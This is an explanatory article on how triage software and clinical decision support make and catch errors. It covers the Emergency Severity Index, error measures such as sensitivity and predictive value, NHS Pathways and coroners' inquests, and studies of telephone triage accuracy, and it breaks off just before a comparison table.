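# Nurse triage software and clinical decision support: how automated triage errors arise and how they are caught

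## What triage software does and how its errors are counted

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it when patients arrive, ambulance services and health advice lines do it by telephone, and some general practices do it through online forms. Staff cannot see everyone at once, so someone has to decide who can safely wait. Most triage software is clinical decision support, which gives staff patient-specific advice, a score or a warning and leaves the decision to them.

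Nurses and call handlers made triage errors before they had software, so a fair test of any tool is whether it leads to fewer or less dangerous errors than staff make without it. The number of errors found depends heavily on who counts them and how.

### The first minutes

In an emergency department, a nurse usually makes the triage decision and has very little time to do so. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* (2024), a study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, triage took between one and five minutes, and 2.4 on average. The nurse first looks at and touches the patient. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), a patient's appearance, effort of breathing, pulse and skin may be enough for a nurse to recognise someone who will die without immediate treatment. Care for that patient should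 not wait for a full set of vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen). For everyone else, the nurse asks about symptoms and medical history, measures vital signs, and assigns an acuity level, the urgency category that determines the patient's place in the queue.

Most US emergency departments (94%, according to the Emergency Nurses Association) use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale. The nurse answers four questions in order. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now? If not, is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If not, how many different kinds of resource will the patient probably need? And do the vital signs give a reason to reconsider the level?

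| ESI level | How the nurse arrives at it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention immediately | Cardiac arrest, anaphylaxis |
| 2 | High risk of getting worse, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Signs of a stroke; fever during chemotherapy |
| 3 | Stable, will probably need two or more resources | Needs blood tests and a chest X-ray |
| 4 | Stable, will probably need one resource | A cut that needs stitches |
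| 5 | Stable, will probably need none | A repeat prescription |

A "resource" is a type of test or treatment. Three different blood tests count as one resource, a blood test plus an X-ray counts as two, and tablets, crutches and simple dressings count as none. The last question applies to patients heading for levels 3 to 5. The nurse should reconsider the level if an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. The scale therefore measures danger at levels 1 and 2, but mostly how much work the patient will make for the department at levels 3 to 5.

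Much of this depends on the nurse's judgement. Studies cited by the Emergency Nurses Association found that nurses assigned the right level 59% of the time and answered the high-risk question correctly about 43% of the time. The association also warns that colleagues sometimes press the triage nurse to lower a patient's level because the department is full. ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, reported in 2023 that 50% to 70% of patients are placed in level 3, the middle of the scale, where waits are long and the course of the illness is uncertain.

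In telephone triage, a nurse or call handler cannot see the patient's colour or feel a pulse, and usually has no vital signs. They rely on the description given by the caller, who may not be the patient, along with the answers to their questions and perhaps the sound of the patient's breathing. The outcome of the assessment is called a disposition, such as an ambulance, a call back within two hours or care at home. Telephone triage services tend to lean towards caution. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (2015) compared the priority that an ambulance dispatch centre gave each call with what the crew found on arrival. Priorities were too high in 78% of cases and too low in 4.6%. The study covered a single centre, and the researchers noted that dispatch services have no agreed target for these figures.

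### Four kinds of tool

The oldest kind of triage software is the question protocol, a fixed tree of questions whose answers lead to a recommended level of care. The software takes the call handler or the patient through the tree one question at a time. Call handlers on England's 111 advice line use one such protocol, NHS Pathways.

Machine-learning triage tools base their recommendations on patterns in past visits. The model uses information the nurse enters, such as age, vital signs and the main complaint, to estimate the risk of outcomes like intensive care, then converts that estimate into a suggested acuity level. TriageGO is one such tool for emergency departments.

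Sepsis and deterioration alerts mostly come later, when the patient is in the department or on a ward. The software computes a risk score from vital signs and test results as they are added to the patient's record, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target because early treatment matters so much.

Language models assign an urgency level based on free text, either the patient's own words or a nurse's note. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs. Some models classify the complaint and vital signs in one step, some question the patient over several turns, and some look up medical literature before answering. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* (Hong, Crowder and colleagues), a review of 40 studies of decision support for triage nurses, found that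 generative models tend to rate patients as more urgent than they are.

### The error measures

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent category than the condition warrants, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one. Undertriage can delay treatment while the patient gets worse. Overtriage is less frightening, but it uses up beds and staff, and *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (2022) adds that it can harm the overtriaged patients themselves through unnecessary tests and treatments.

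For a tool that sorts patients into "urgent" and "not urgent", three further measures matter. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients whom the tool identifies. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it correctly leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct. They can point in quite different directions. Suppose 10,000 people arrive at an emergency department, 200 of them critically ill, and a tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

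| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises an alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Tool stays silent | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool finds 160 of the 200 and misses 40. It also raises 980 false alarms, because its 10% false alarm rate applies to a very large group. Of its 1,140 alerts, 160 are right, a positive predictive value of about 14%. A nurse using it will see roughly six false alarms for every true one. Overall accuracy does not help in spotting this problem, because a tool that never raised an alert would be right for about 98% of patients, compared with about 89.8% for this one.

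Moving the threshold (the risk score above which the software raises an alert) reduces one type of error but increases the other. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 90% and cut specificity to 80%, the tool would identify 20 more critically ill patients and raise 980 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra patient identified. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what staff do with an alert and what they neglect while responding to it.

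A triage tool's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, depends on how common critical illness is as well as on the quality of the tool. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, treated ESI levels 1 and 2 as the "alert" and tested them on 418,025 visits to one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. The critical outcome was death in hospital or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. Specificity was lower in patients aged 80 and over than in those aged 18 to 64, at 48.8% against 69.0%. Yet the positive predictive value was twice as high in the older group, at 20.2% against 10.1%, because 12.7% of older patients had the critical outcome, compared with 3.9% of younger patients.

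Developers often report a different figure, the area under the curve or C-statistic. It is the probability that a patient with the bad outcome received a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, argued that it misleads hospitals choosing a warning score because it doesn't account for how rare deterioration is, at about 0.02 events per patient-day. *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)* (2025) reports that this widely used points score had a seemingly good C-statistic of 0.807 for predicting which emergency patients needed time-critical treatment. But at a threshold of more than 4 points, it would have missed about half of those patients, and three-quarters of the patients above the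 threshold didn't need such treatment.

In a review of AI-assisted triage, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found an average area under the curve of 0.874. They similarly cautioned that such a figure does not establish that a tool is better at the thresholds clinicians would use. Their modelling suggests that AI assistance could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, with 45 to 120 more false alarms. These projections are based on assumptions, and nobody has yet observed such results in a working department.

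### Why "correct" triage is hard to define

All these measures depend on knowing which patients were truly urgent. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients and pointed out that urgency has no generally accepted reference standard for judging whether a triage decision was right. Researchers instead use expert opinion, what later happened to the patient, or the amount of care the patient used.

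*Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems* (2022) covered studies that tested software on written cases, and all of them used expert opinion as the standard. But clinicians often disagree about the same case, and a standard based on their opinions favours clinicians over software. Even careful clinicians can disagree, because how urgent a case is depends partly on how much risk of a missed illness they will accept to save staff time. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence* (2026) used a physician's judgement as the standard for 1,505 children and reported an undertriage rate of 34.5% for nurses (the study's own case table adds up to about 27%). Either figure is several times the rate that other standards give for children.

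Later outcomes look more objective, but the choice of outcome can change the result substantially. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, recalculated the ESI's performance from one published set of patients. With the nurses' decisions unchanged, sensitivity was 89% for patients who died in the emergency department, 58% for patients who died at any point in their hospital stay, and 60% for patients who went to intensive or coronary care. Someone who dies on the ninth day may have been stable on the first, so the 58% does not necessarily reflect bad triage. The Emergency Nurses Association reminds nurses that some level 1 patients, such as those with anaphylaxis or very low blood sugar, recover fast enough to go home. If the standard is admission or death, correct triage of these patients can also look like a false alarm.

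Treatment makes outcomes an even less reliable standard for judging triage. Suppose a nurse recognises probable sepsis and assigns level 2, a doctor gives antibiotics within minutes, and the patient never needs intensive care. A study that judges triage by whether patients needed intensive care will count the nurse's correct decision as overtriage. Uffen, van Goor and colleagues, in *Sepsis Scores Underestimate Outcome in Sepsis Patients in the Emergency Department*, call this the treatment paradox: a strong predictor of death will look weaker if it also prompts treatment that prevents death. Software trained on records of treated patients may likewise underestimate the danger of a presentation because treatment prevented the harm. Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, used data from King's College Hospital in London to show how warning systems already in use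 can produce paradoxical results when researchers evaluate new models. The ambulance dispatch researchers compared priorities with the crew's findings on scene because treatment on the way would have affected any later assessment.

Counting resources avoids some of this, but it makes the result depend partly on doctors' habits. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, note that one emergency physician can use twice as many resources as another. A patient assigned level 3 may count as correctly triaged if the doctor orders a scan and blood tests, but as overtriaged if the doctor orders neither.

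Studies also define undertriage differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026) reports undertriage rates for AI tools ranging from 2% to 17.2% across studies, with the lowest rate coming from a study that used a stricter definition, limited to harm. Srirag and colleagues found that evaluations of language models typically use notes that already contain facts from later in the visit, which inflates the models' apparent accuracy.

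### How often nurses get it wrong

The study by Sax and colleagues is the largest measurement of human triage error and the usual baseline for software. It covers 5,315,176 adult visits from 2016 to 2020 to 21 emergency departments in the Kaiser Permanente Northern California health system, all of which used version 4 of the ESI. Because there were too many charts to review by hand, five emergency physicians and three nurses wrote rules that a computer could apply to the electronic record. They graded treatments by how critical they were, with lifesaving measures in the first hour at the top, and combined the grades with resource counts. A level 3 patient who later received a treatment in the two most critical grades counted as undertriaged. A level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two resources counted as overtriaged. Clinicians then checked 200 random records without seeing the computer's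 classifications and agreed with 96% of them.

By these rules, nurses overtriaged 28.9% of visits and undertriaged 3.3%. The undertriage rate is a share of all visits, and most visitors are not critically ill, so it can be low even if nurses undertriage many of the critical patients. Among patients whose treatment fell in the two most critical grades, nurses placed 65.9% in level 1 or 2. About a third went into level 3 or lower, including patients with septic shock who needed a breathing tube and, at level 4, patients with strokes who needed clot-dissolving drugs.

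After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. Black men had a 41.0% higher risk of undertriage than White women. The risk of undertriage was also 30.3% higher for patients who took insulin or a sulfonylurea (a diabetes drug that can cause low blood sugar) and 36.7% higher for patients with a recent stay in intensive care. Undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals, so some of what looks like individual error probably comes from local practice.

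The rules classify triage decisions in hindsight, based on what the patient later needed, and cannot fully separate a missed illness from one that developed in the waiting room. Many of the undertriaged level 3 patients were classified that way because they received concentrated dextrose, a treatment for low blood sugar, and the blood sugar of some may have fallen while they waited. Sax and colleagues considered only about a third of the undertriage meaningful. Version 5 of the ESI has since replaced the version they studied.

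A follow-up study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), applied the same rules to 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies: a major heart attack, a tear in the aorta, or bleeding around the brain. The rules marked 36.7% as undertriaged, although nurses had put only 20.8% in level 3 or a less urgent level. Part of the gap comes from heart attack patients at level 2 who reached the catheterisation laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked arteries, within an hour. Under the rules, these patients should have been at level 1, but the current ESI handbook does not count catheterisation of a stable patient as a lifesaving intervention. The rules did worse on overtriage. In a check of 50 records, the researchers agreed with fewer than half of the overtriage labels.

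The delays differed by condition. Undertriaged patients with a torn aorta waited 46 minutes for a scan order, compared with 37 minutes for correctly triaged patients, and stayed in the department about an hour longer. For heart attacks, the difference in time to an ECG was under a minute. These hospitals have a nurse-driven protocol for rapid ECGs, which seems to have caught the undertriaged patients.

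Error rates are different for children. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) covers the same 21 departments. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that in this study 34.1% of visits were correctly triaged, 58.5% were overtriaged and 7.4% were undertriaged. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2026) gives similar rates for 74,564 children's behavioural health visits, with 57.1% overtriaged and 8.5% undertriaged.

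The newest large estimate for adults, Nguyen's, is much more favorable to nurses. Only 12.4% of patients with a critical outcome had been placed in levels 3 to 5, a sensitivity of nearly 88%. Some of the difference arises because Nguyen's outcome was narrower than Kaiser's list of treatments. But the Boston nurses also put 39% of all patients in the top two levels, compared with 18% at Kaiser, and placing more patients there captures more of the critical cases. From Nguyen's counts, about 14% of the patients in levels 1 and 2 had a critical outcome, close to the share for the hypothetical tool above.

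The choice of denominator can change which group has the higher undertriage rate. Among patients with a critical outcome, nurses in Boston undertriaged 11.1% of those aged 80 and over and 14.0% of those aged 18 to 64. Per 100 visits, however, they undertriaged 1.42 critical cases in the older group and 0.55 in the younger, because a much larger share of the older patients were seriously ill. A tool with 80% sensitivity would score higher than the Kaiser nurses and lower than the Boston ones, but a fair comparison would require testing all three on the same patients with the same definition of urgent.

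## Question-by-question protocols in telephone and online triage

The nurses at Kaiser and in Boston could see and touch their patients. In England, a person who rings the 111 advice line or the 999 emergency number usually speaks first to a call handler with no clinical qualification, who reads questions from a screen and enters the answers. On every 111 line, and on more than half of the 999 lines, those questions come from NHS Pathways, software in use since 2005. NHS England, which maintains it, wrote in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), a letter to a London coroner, that it is used for more than 2.5 million telephone, online and face-to-face assessments a month.

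### From the first question to the disposition

A Pathways call handler first checks for threats to life, beginning with whether the patient is conscious and breathing. NHS Digital, the agency then in charge of the software, explained in *Inquest into the death of Shanté Andreé Marie Turay-Thomas* (2020) that the 999 and 111 versions use identical questions, except for one extra opening question on 999 about the nature of the call. If someone is calling on the patient's behalf, a question introduced in January 2020 prompts the handler to ask to speak to the patient.

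The next steps depend on the patient's age. NHS England described the steps for a toddler (aged one to under five) in *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026). Category 1 is England's fastest ambulance response, and category 2 is the next fastest.

| Toddler recorded as | Question | Answer that ends the assessment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not conscious | Breathing in and out normally? | No, or not sure | Category 1 |
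| Not conscious, breathing normally | At least two breaths every 10 seconds? | No, or not sure | Category 1 |
| Not conscious, at least two breaths every 10 seconds | Noisy breathing? | Yes, or not sure | Category 1 |
| Conscious | Fighting desperately for every breath? | Yes, followed by a few more questions | Category 1 or 2 |

On-screen notes help the handler interpret the last question. A toddler fighting for breath may be unable to cry properly, may grunt with each breath, or may have a chest that sucks inwards.

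If none of this leads to an ambulance, the handler asks for the main symptom and picks a matching pathway, such as vomiting or abdominal pain. Each pathway also runs from the most serious possibilities to the least. The vomiting pathway begins with questions about unconsciousness, signs of shock and severe breathlessness, then covers confusion, vomiting blood and repeated vomiting. The assessment ends at the first answer that leads to a disposition.

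Stopping at the first positive answer saves time. If the questions are strictly ordered by urgency, it doesn't delay the response, because the remaining questions could only lead to a slower one. The risk comes from questions that appear only after a particular earlier answer, and from signs that are not on the list. Stopping early may also leave the clinician who takes over with less information about the patient.

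Call handlers do not routinely ask about medical history. According to NHS Digital (2021), these questions could delay the assessment of life-threatening symptoms, and a non-clinician cannot safely judge what a past illness means. Some pathways make exceptions, so a caller with chest pain is asked about heart conditions. The handler can type other details into a free-text box for the next clinician to read, but they do not affect the disposition. After a death in Cornwall, a coroner proposed that certain words in the box, such as those describing a rash that does not fade under pressure, should raise an automatic red flag. Pathways' deputy clinical director declined (Worwood, 2019, *Inquest into the death of Jennifer Mary Withey*). Worwood argued that a flag could contradict the answers already entered, leaving a non-clinician to choose between them, and that it would rely on handlers without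 clinical training to describe symptoms accurately. Worwood also thought that software for interpreting free text was not yet good enough.

The main safeguard is a rule about when to stop using the tree. NHS Digital defined a "complex call" as one that isn't straightforward and takes the handler to the limit of their knowledge. Some calls always count as complex:

- The caller has several symptoms and cannot say which is the main one.
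- The handler cannot get adequate information.
- The question concerns medication or a medical procedure.
- The caller mentions a medical history that might complicate matters.

In these cases the handler should use the Early Exit function to transfer the call to a clinician. The handler should also seek clinical input after three "not sure" answers, according to NHS England's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2025). The training motto is "If in doubt, shout." Services that use Pathways must have clinicians available at all hours, and they audit a sample of calls each month.

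About half of 111 callers go on to a second assessment. According to *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025), about 24% of calls go directly to emergency care, 8% to services such as general practices or pharmacies, and 15% to self-care. Most of the rest go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, phones the patient back and triages them again.

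Pathways also supports online triage, where patients answer the questions themselves. Nobody hears their breathing or follows up a vague answer, so more depends on the wording of each question. A completed form may also sit unread.

### Nurse lines in the United States

American nurse lines mostly work from the Schmitt-Thompson protocols. Their publisher, Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content, says in *Gold-Standard Nurse Telehealth Triage Guidelines* that 95% of medical call centres in North America use them. The basic logic is the same as in Pathways. The publisher's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2026) lists 265 protocols for children and 268 for adults, each with its questions in descending order of urgency, so the nurse can stop at the first "yes".

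The main difference is that a registered nurse asks the questions and has more freedom in using them. Before opening a protocol, the nurse takes a short history that includes long-term illnesses, medicines and recent hospital stays. The nurse can skip a question if the answer is already clear, but must know the answer to every question at one level before moving down to the next. For a child with breathing trouble, the guide tells nurses to ask about blue colouring and to have the parent bring the child to the phone so that the nurse can listen. If a patient sounds very sick or weak, the nurse should have them seen immediately, even if the answer to every protocol question is no. Choosing the protocol is still a weak point, and the guide warns that the wrong one can cause serious errors.

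Nurses may choose a more urgent disposition than the protocol recommends, which the guide describes as medically safe. The guide discourages choosing a less urgent one and warns of legal consequences. These rules should make overtriage the more common error, and a study at the Mayo Clinic, a large US health system, is consistent with that. Nurses on its telephone line could ask an emergency physician for a second opinion on the protocol's recommendation. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15,196 of these consultations from October 2020 to July 2024. The physicians agreed with the protocol in 56% of cases, chose something less urgent in 34% and something more urgent in 10%.

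The 34% probably overstates how often the protocols are too cautious. The health system encouraged nurses to call a physician when the protocol recommended immediate care, and 73% of the consultations started with that recommendation, which left little room for an upgrade. An upgrade also did not always mean that the protocol had missed something. If a patient needed to be seen within four hours and the clinic was about to close, the physician had to choose between the emergency department and a longer wait. About a third of the downgraded patients still went to an emergency department within 72 hours, and 92% of those went home from there. The study did not track deaths, intensive care or missed diagnoses, so it cannot establish that the downgrades were safe.

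These are also physicians' decisions, so they don't show how often nurses depart from the protocol on their own. Researchers would need the calls that never reached a physician to measure that, and Fogelson and colleagues did not have them. The line now handles more than 400,000 calls a year.

### A sign that no question covers

The clearest accounts of how Pathways calls go wrong come from coroners. When an inquest in England or Wales reveals a continuing risk to life, the coroner must send a prevention of future deaths report to whoever could reduce the risk. The recipient has 56 days to reply.

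Theo Tuikubulau was three when he died of sepsis in July 2022, after a streptococcal infection. In the days before his death, his mother called 999 and 111 several times. She said his lips had turned "a little blue" and he was fighting for every breath. Devon's 111 service used Pathways, but its 999 service used a commercial rival, the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), launched in 1979. In *Theo Tuikubulau*, the coroner, Wiltshire (2026), found that the same information led to a category 1 response under MPDS and a category 2 response under Pathways. Tyla (2025) reported that the ambulance trust's head of emergency operations told the inquest he believed help would have come in less than 90 minutes if his team had taken the 111 call.

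In September 2025, NHS England explained to the coroner how MPDS and NHS Pathways differ. MPDS treats a caller's report of blue skin or lips (cyanosis) as a report of ineffective breathing. NHS Pathways had no question about cyanosis, so the sign could not trigger a category 1 response. NHS England promised a review.

In March 2026, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) reported that neither system needed to change. If every patient with any degree of cyanosis received a category 1 response, there would be too many such calls and the sickest patients might wait longer. Cyanosis also results from ineffective breathing, and both systems already ask about breathing. Theo had been fighting for breath and drifting in and out of consciousness, and NHS England maintained that such a child would now get category 1 under either system. It added that staff in 999 control rooms listen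 for key phrases, including blue or grey lips, before formal triage starts, and that control rooms have more clinicians than before to reassess calls.

The concern about too many category 1 calls is serious. Ambulance dispatch already leans heavily towards overtriage, and each vehicle sent to a patient who could have waited is unavailable to someone who needs it immediately. The key phrases are less relevant to this case because they belong to the 999 service, and Theo's Pathways assessment took place on 111.

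Wiltshire wrote back in April to ask how the two systems could now agree, when the inquest had heard that both triaged Theo correctly and reached different answers. NHS England replied in June that call handlers should record a child under five as unconscious if the child is going in and out of consciousness. It said both providers had run a test call for a child like this who was also fighting for breath, and both had reached category 1.

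The same letter implies that the systems can still disagree about a toddler whom the handler records as conscious. MPDS assigns category 1 if the caller says at the outset that the child is fighting for breath or turning blue, whether or not the child is conscious. It assigns category 2 if the caller first describes milder breathing trouble and it emerges only later that the child is turning blue. Pathways assigns a conscious toddler fighting for breath to category 1 or 2, depending on the next few answers.

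In response, NHS England promised to advise 111 and 999 services by the end of June that handlers need immediate support when they cannot tell whether a young child is fully conscious, and that "in and out" means unconscious. It did not change the questions. The advice should help if handlers remember it during a frightening call.

Pathways and MPDS had diverged before. Shanté Turay-Thomas died in September 2018 after a severe allergic reaction. Pathways put her symptoms in category 2, while London's 999 service would have put them in category 1 if called directly. NHS England reviewed the coding in May 2019, and the Pathways category changed that October. NHS Digital told the coroner that it had no detailed knowledge of MPDS, a competitor's product, and that keeping the two systems aligned was NHS England's job.

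### A history that changes what a symptom means

*Muluembet Yohanes* (Lee, 2026), the coroner's account, describes what followed a 111 call about Yohanes, aged 53. In January 2025, she had surgery to remove a giant tumour from her pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. The hospital discharged her three days later with written advice to seek medical help immediately if she vomited more than once. Four days after that, her son rang 111 and reported brain surgery and 48 hours of vomiting.

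Pathways had no category for neurosurgery, and its vomiting questions did not mention neurosurgery. The call handler wrongly entered the operation as a "head injury", which gave the call a higher priority than it would otherwise have had. The disposition was to speak to a clinician within two hours, and one rang back in just under an hour. The clinician heard about the tumour operation and the vomiting and advised Yohanes to stay at home, drink, and eat small amounts. Nobody on either call asked what the hospital had told her to watch for. The next morning she had a probable seizure and a cardiac arrest, caused by a dangerously low sodium level, a known complication of the operation. She died on 25 February. Lee could not say whether earlier recognition would have saved her.

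London Ambulance Service had recommended adding neurosurgery to the notes that accompany the head injury and vomiting pathways. NHS England declined, arguing that Pathways assesses symptoms and that no system could include a question for every operation and condition. It said a dangerous complication should be identifiable from its effects, such as confusion, drowsiness or failure to respond normally, which the pathways check for first. The head injury pathway was the wrong one for vomiting with no injury.

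NHS England also pointed to parts of the system that should catch such a patient. One is "Predetermined management plans", a route for callers with a recent hospital discharge or specific medical instructions. It can lead to an ambulance, the emergency department or the patient's own ward. Handlers should also probe for details and pass complicated calls to a clinician. Some pathways also ask about any operation in the last seven days, and a "yes" leads to further clinical assessment if nothing more serious has come up. NHS England acknowledged that a call may reach a disposition before that question appears. Yohanes had her operation exactly seven days before her son's first call.

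Adding a prompt for every procedure would lengthen an already long questionnaire for every caller. But relying on symptoms works badly when a patient's history changes what a symptom means. Vomiting twice is minor for most adults, but it was the warning sign this patient's surgical team had specified. Lee's third suggestion, a question about discharge advice, would cover many operations at once. NHS England did not add the question, but said it would re-examine the training and the management-plan route so that handlers consider that route even when a caller does not mention surgery.

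A prompt about neurosurgery might not have changed much. The first call led to an urgent clinical assessment, as the seven-day question would have. The clinician who called back advised home care despite knowing about the operation.

### A patient who could not answer

Hannah Royle was 16, autistic and non-verbal, with a severe learning disability. On 20 June 2020 she began vomiting, and her father rang 111 in mid-afternoon. The disposition from that call was for a primary care doctor to contact the family within 12 hours. Her mother rang at about six o'clock. Hannah was still retching and could not keep fluids down, her abdomen was "tight as a drum", and her mother suspected a blockage.

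The call handler worked through the abdominal pain pathway and got three "not sure" answers, which is unsurprising when a parent has to describe pain for a child who cannot speak. He consulted the clinical advisor on duty, who told him to ask more questions. He then told Hannah's mother to drive her to hospital. Hannah had a cardiac arrest on the way. Her stomach had twisted, and doctors drained 3.5 litres of fluid from it. She died on 1 July.

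In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths*, the coroner, Henderson (2021), concluded that neglect had contributed to the death. Both handlers had completed the algorithm incorrectly, taken no account of Hannah's disabilities, and failed to recognise a complex case. She called the clinical advisor's skill and expertise "wholly inadequate". She also criticised the software because it made no allowance for disability and, in her view, its abdominal pain questions could not distinguish well enough between possible causes.

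NHS Digital agreed that both calls met the definition of a complex call and should have gone to a clinician instead of continuing down the abdominal pain pathway. It disagreed about the software, arguing that a blanket rule for everyone with a learning disability would be unsafe. It had also reviewed the abdominal pain questions with the Royal College of Emergency Medicine and a Scottish surgical college, and the review found them robust for symptoms of bowel obstruction. NHS Digital did not change the pathway, but it released new training on learning disabilities in September 2021.

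NHS England took a similar position after the death of a newborn, Oscar Keenan, in June 2024. His father reported that Oscar was not behaving normally, and the disposition was an assessment by a GP within an hour. NHS England considered that the algorithm "functioned as intended". But Oscar's breathing was audible on the call, and this and his father's description should have prompted the handler to bring in a clinician at once.

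This is a coherent defence of the software, since a tree of questions cannot cover every patient and staff need a way to leave it. But a person without clinical training has to recognise when to do so, and a patient whose illness is hard to recognise may not prompt them to. Reaching a clinician does not always help either. In Hannah's second call, the handler asked for help after the third "not sure", and the advisor sent him back to the questions.

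### A very sick child who did not fit the questions

In October 2015, six-year-old Sebastian Hibberd developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides inside the next part and blocks it. His father rang 111 at about 8.45 on a Monday morning. ITV News' *More children could die, coroner warns, as he demands NHS 111 changes* reports that Sebastian had green vomit, cold hands and feet and stomach pain, and was confused and delirious. Nobody recognised the danger until another call at 13.54. He had a cardiac arrest at home and died that day. The coroner, Ian Arrow, thought that treatment after the first call would more likely than not have saved him.

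Patient Safety Learning, a UK charity, lists Arrow's concerns about the questions themselves. At the time of the inquest, Pathways had no question about cold hands and feet for children over five. It had a question about green vomit, a possible sign of a blocked bowel, but for children over five this appeared only after severe pain lasting more than four hours, and Sebastian's answers would not have triggered it. Whether the question appeared therefore depended on a parent's estimate of a six-year-old's pain, and Arrow did not think the questions allowed a meaningful assessment of pain in a child. He also asked NHS England to consider a fail-safe under which repeated calls about the same child would lead to a face-to-face appointment with a doctor.

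This time NHS Digital changed the software, lowering the requirement for emergency treatment from green vomit with severe pain to green vomit with moderate pain. It also introduced training and posters on complex calls. But it denied that there had been a fault. Pulse's *NHS 111 updated protocols after it was blamed for death* quotes it as saying that the data had not given "any indication that the pathways are deficient", or that the existing questions were missing children with green vomit. NHS Digital presented the change as a precaution that would also help to build evidence. Sebastian's parents thought that the change did not go far enough and that green vomit and cold hands and feet should warrant urgent attention in their own right.

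Another coroner described a broader problem after a small child died of an untreated twisted bowel. Young children "do not present like adults when they are very unwell", according to the coroner's report (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2019). They cannot describe their symptoms in a way that suits set questions, and phone staff depend on what the parents notice.

### From single deaths to error rates

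In 2019 the *Health Service Journal* reviewed coroners' reports issued since 2015 and found 11 deaths that had led coroners to raise safety concerns about Pathways, according to Lovell's *Safety concerns raised about software used to triage NHS 111 calls*. NHS England replied that 111 handles more than 16 million calls a year and that such incidents are extremely rare. NHS Digital said it had made every change it judged clinically necessary. It had rejected one request, for a tool to analyse dying patients' gasping breaths, because the tool might delay instructions for resuscitation.

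Dividing 11 by the number of calls does not give an error rate. Coroners investigate only some deaths, and they issue a warning only where they see a remaining risk. They do not hear about patients who survived a bad delay, or whose families never connected the death with the call. They also don't see the calls in which the same questions sent a similar patient to hospital in time. Most of the 16 million calls would not have ended in a death whatever the software recommended, so they reveal little about how it handles the dangerous ones. An inquest can establish that a question about green vomit led to the wrong answer, but not how many children this affected.

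To measure error rates, researchers need to follow large numbers of callers and find out what happened to them. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* covers 40,261 people who contacted NHS 111 with suspected COVID-19, of whom 1,200 died or needed organ support within 30 days. Triage had directed 890 of those to an ambulance or an urgent assessment, a sensitivity of 74.2%. The other 310 had been advised to look after themselves or seek non-urgent care, and made up about 1.3% of everyone given that advice. Some may have been fairly well when they rang and worsened later, but counting each patient's last call instead of the first raised sensitivity only to 77.3%.

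Ambulance lines made the opposite trade-off. In *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage*, a study of 12,653 suspected COVID-19 patients, call handlers sent an ambulance to 95% of those who later died or needed organ support, but also to 83% of those who did not. Both studies concern one new disease during a pandemic, so their rates may not apply to other patients, such as a child with abdominal pain.

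In *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021) looked at a wider range of illness, linking 3.6 million 111 calls in Yorkshire and the Humber to emergency department records. Of the patients advised to care for themselves or see a primary care service, 11% went to an emergency department. Sexton and colleagues, citing this study, add that 37% of those patients were admitted to hospital. Some of the visits probably reflect undertriage, and others were probably by patients who got worse and were right to go.

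In a Danish study, *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), 24 physicians assessed recordings of 1,294 out-of-hours calls. They found clinically relevant undertriage in 3.7% of calls taken by nurses with decision support and 7.3% of those taken by GPs. The nurses overtriaged 9.1% of their calls, and their risk of overtriage was significantly higher than the GPs'. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the triager's profession.

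The study by Sexton and colleagues comes closest to testing Pathways against clinicians on the same patients. It covers 98,946 calls in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020. A call handler using Pathways triaged each patient first, then a clinician rang back and triaged them again using different software. The researchers compared both decisions with what happened in the next 24 hours. In the bottom row, the second figure comes directly from the study, and the first is calculated from its table of urgency levels.

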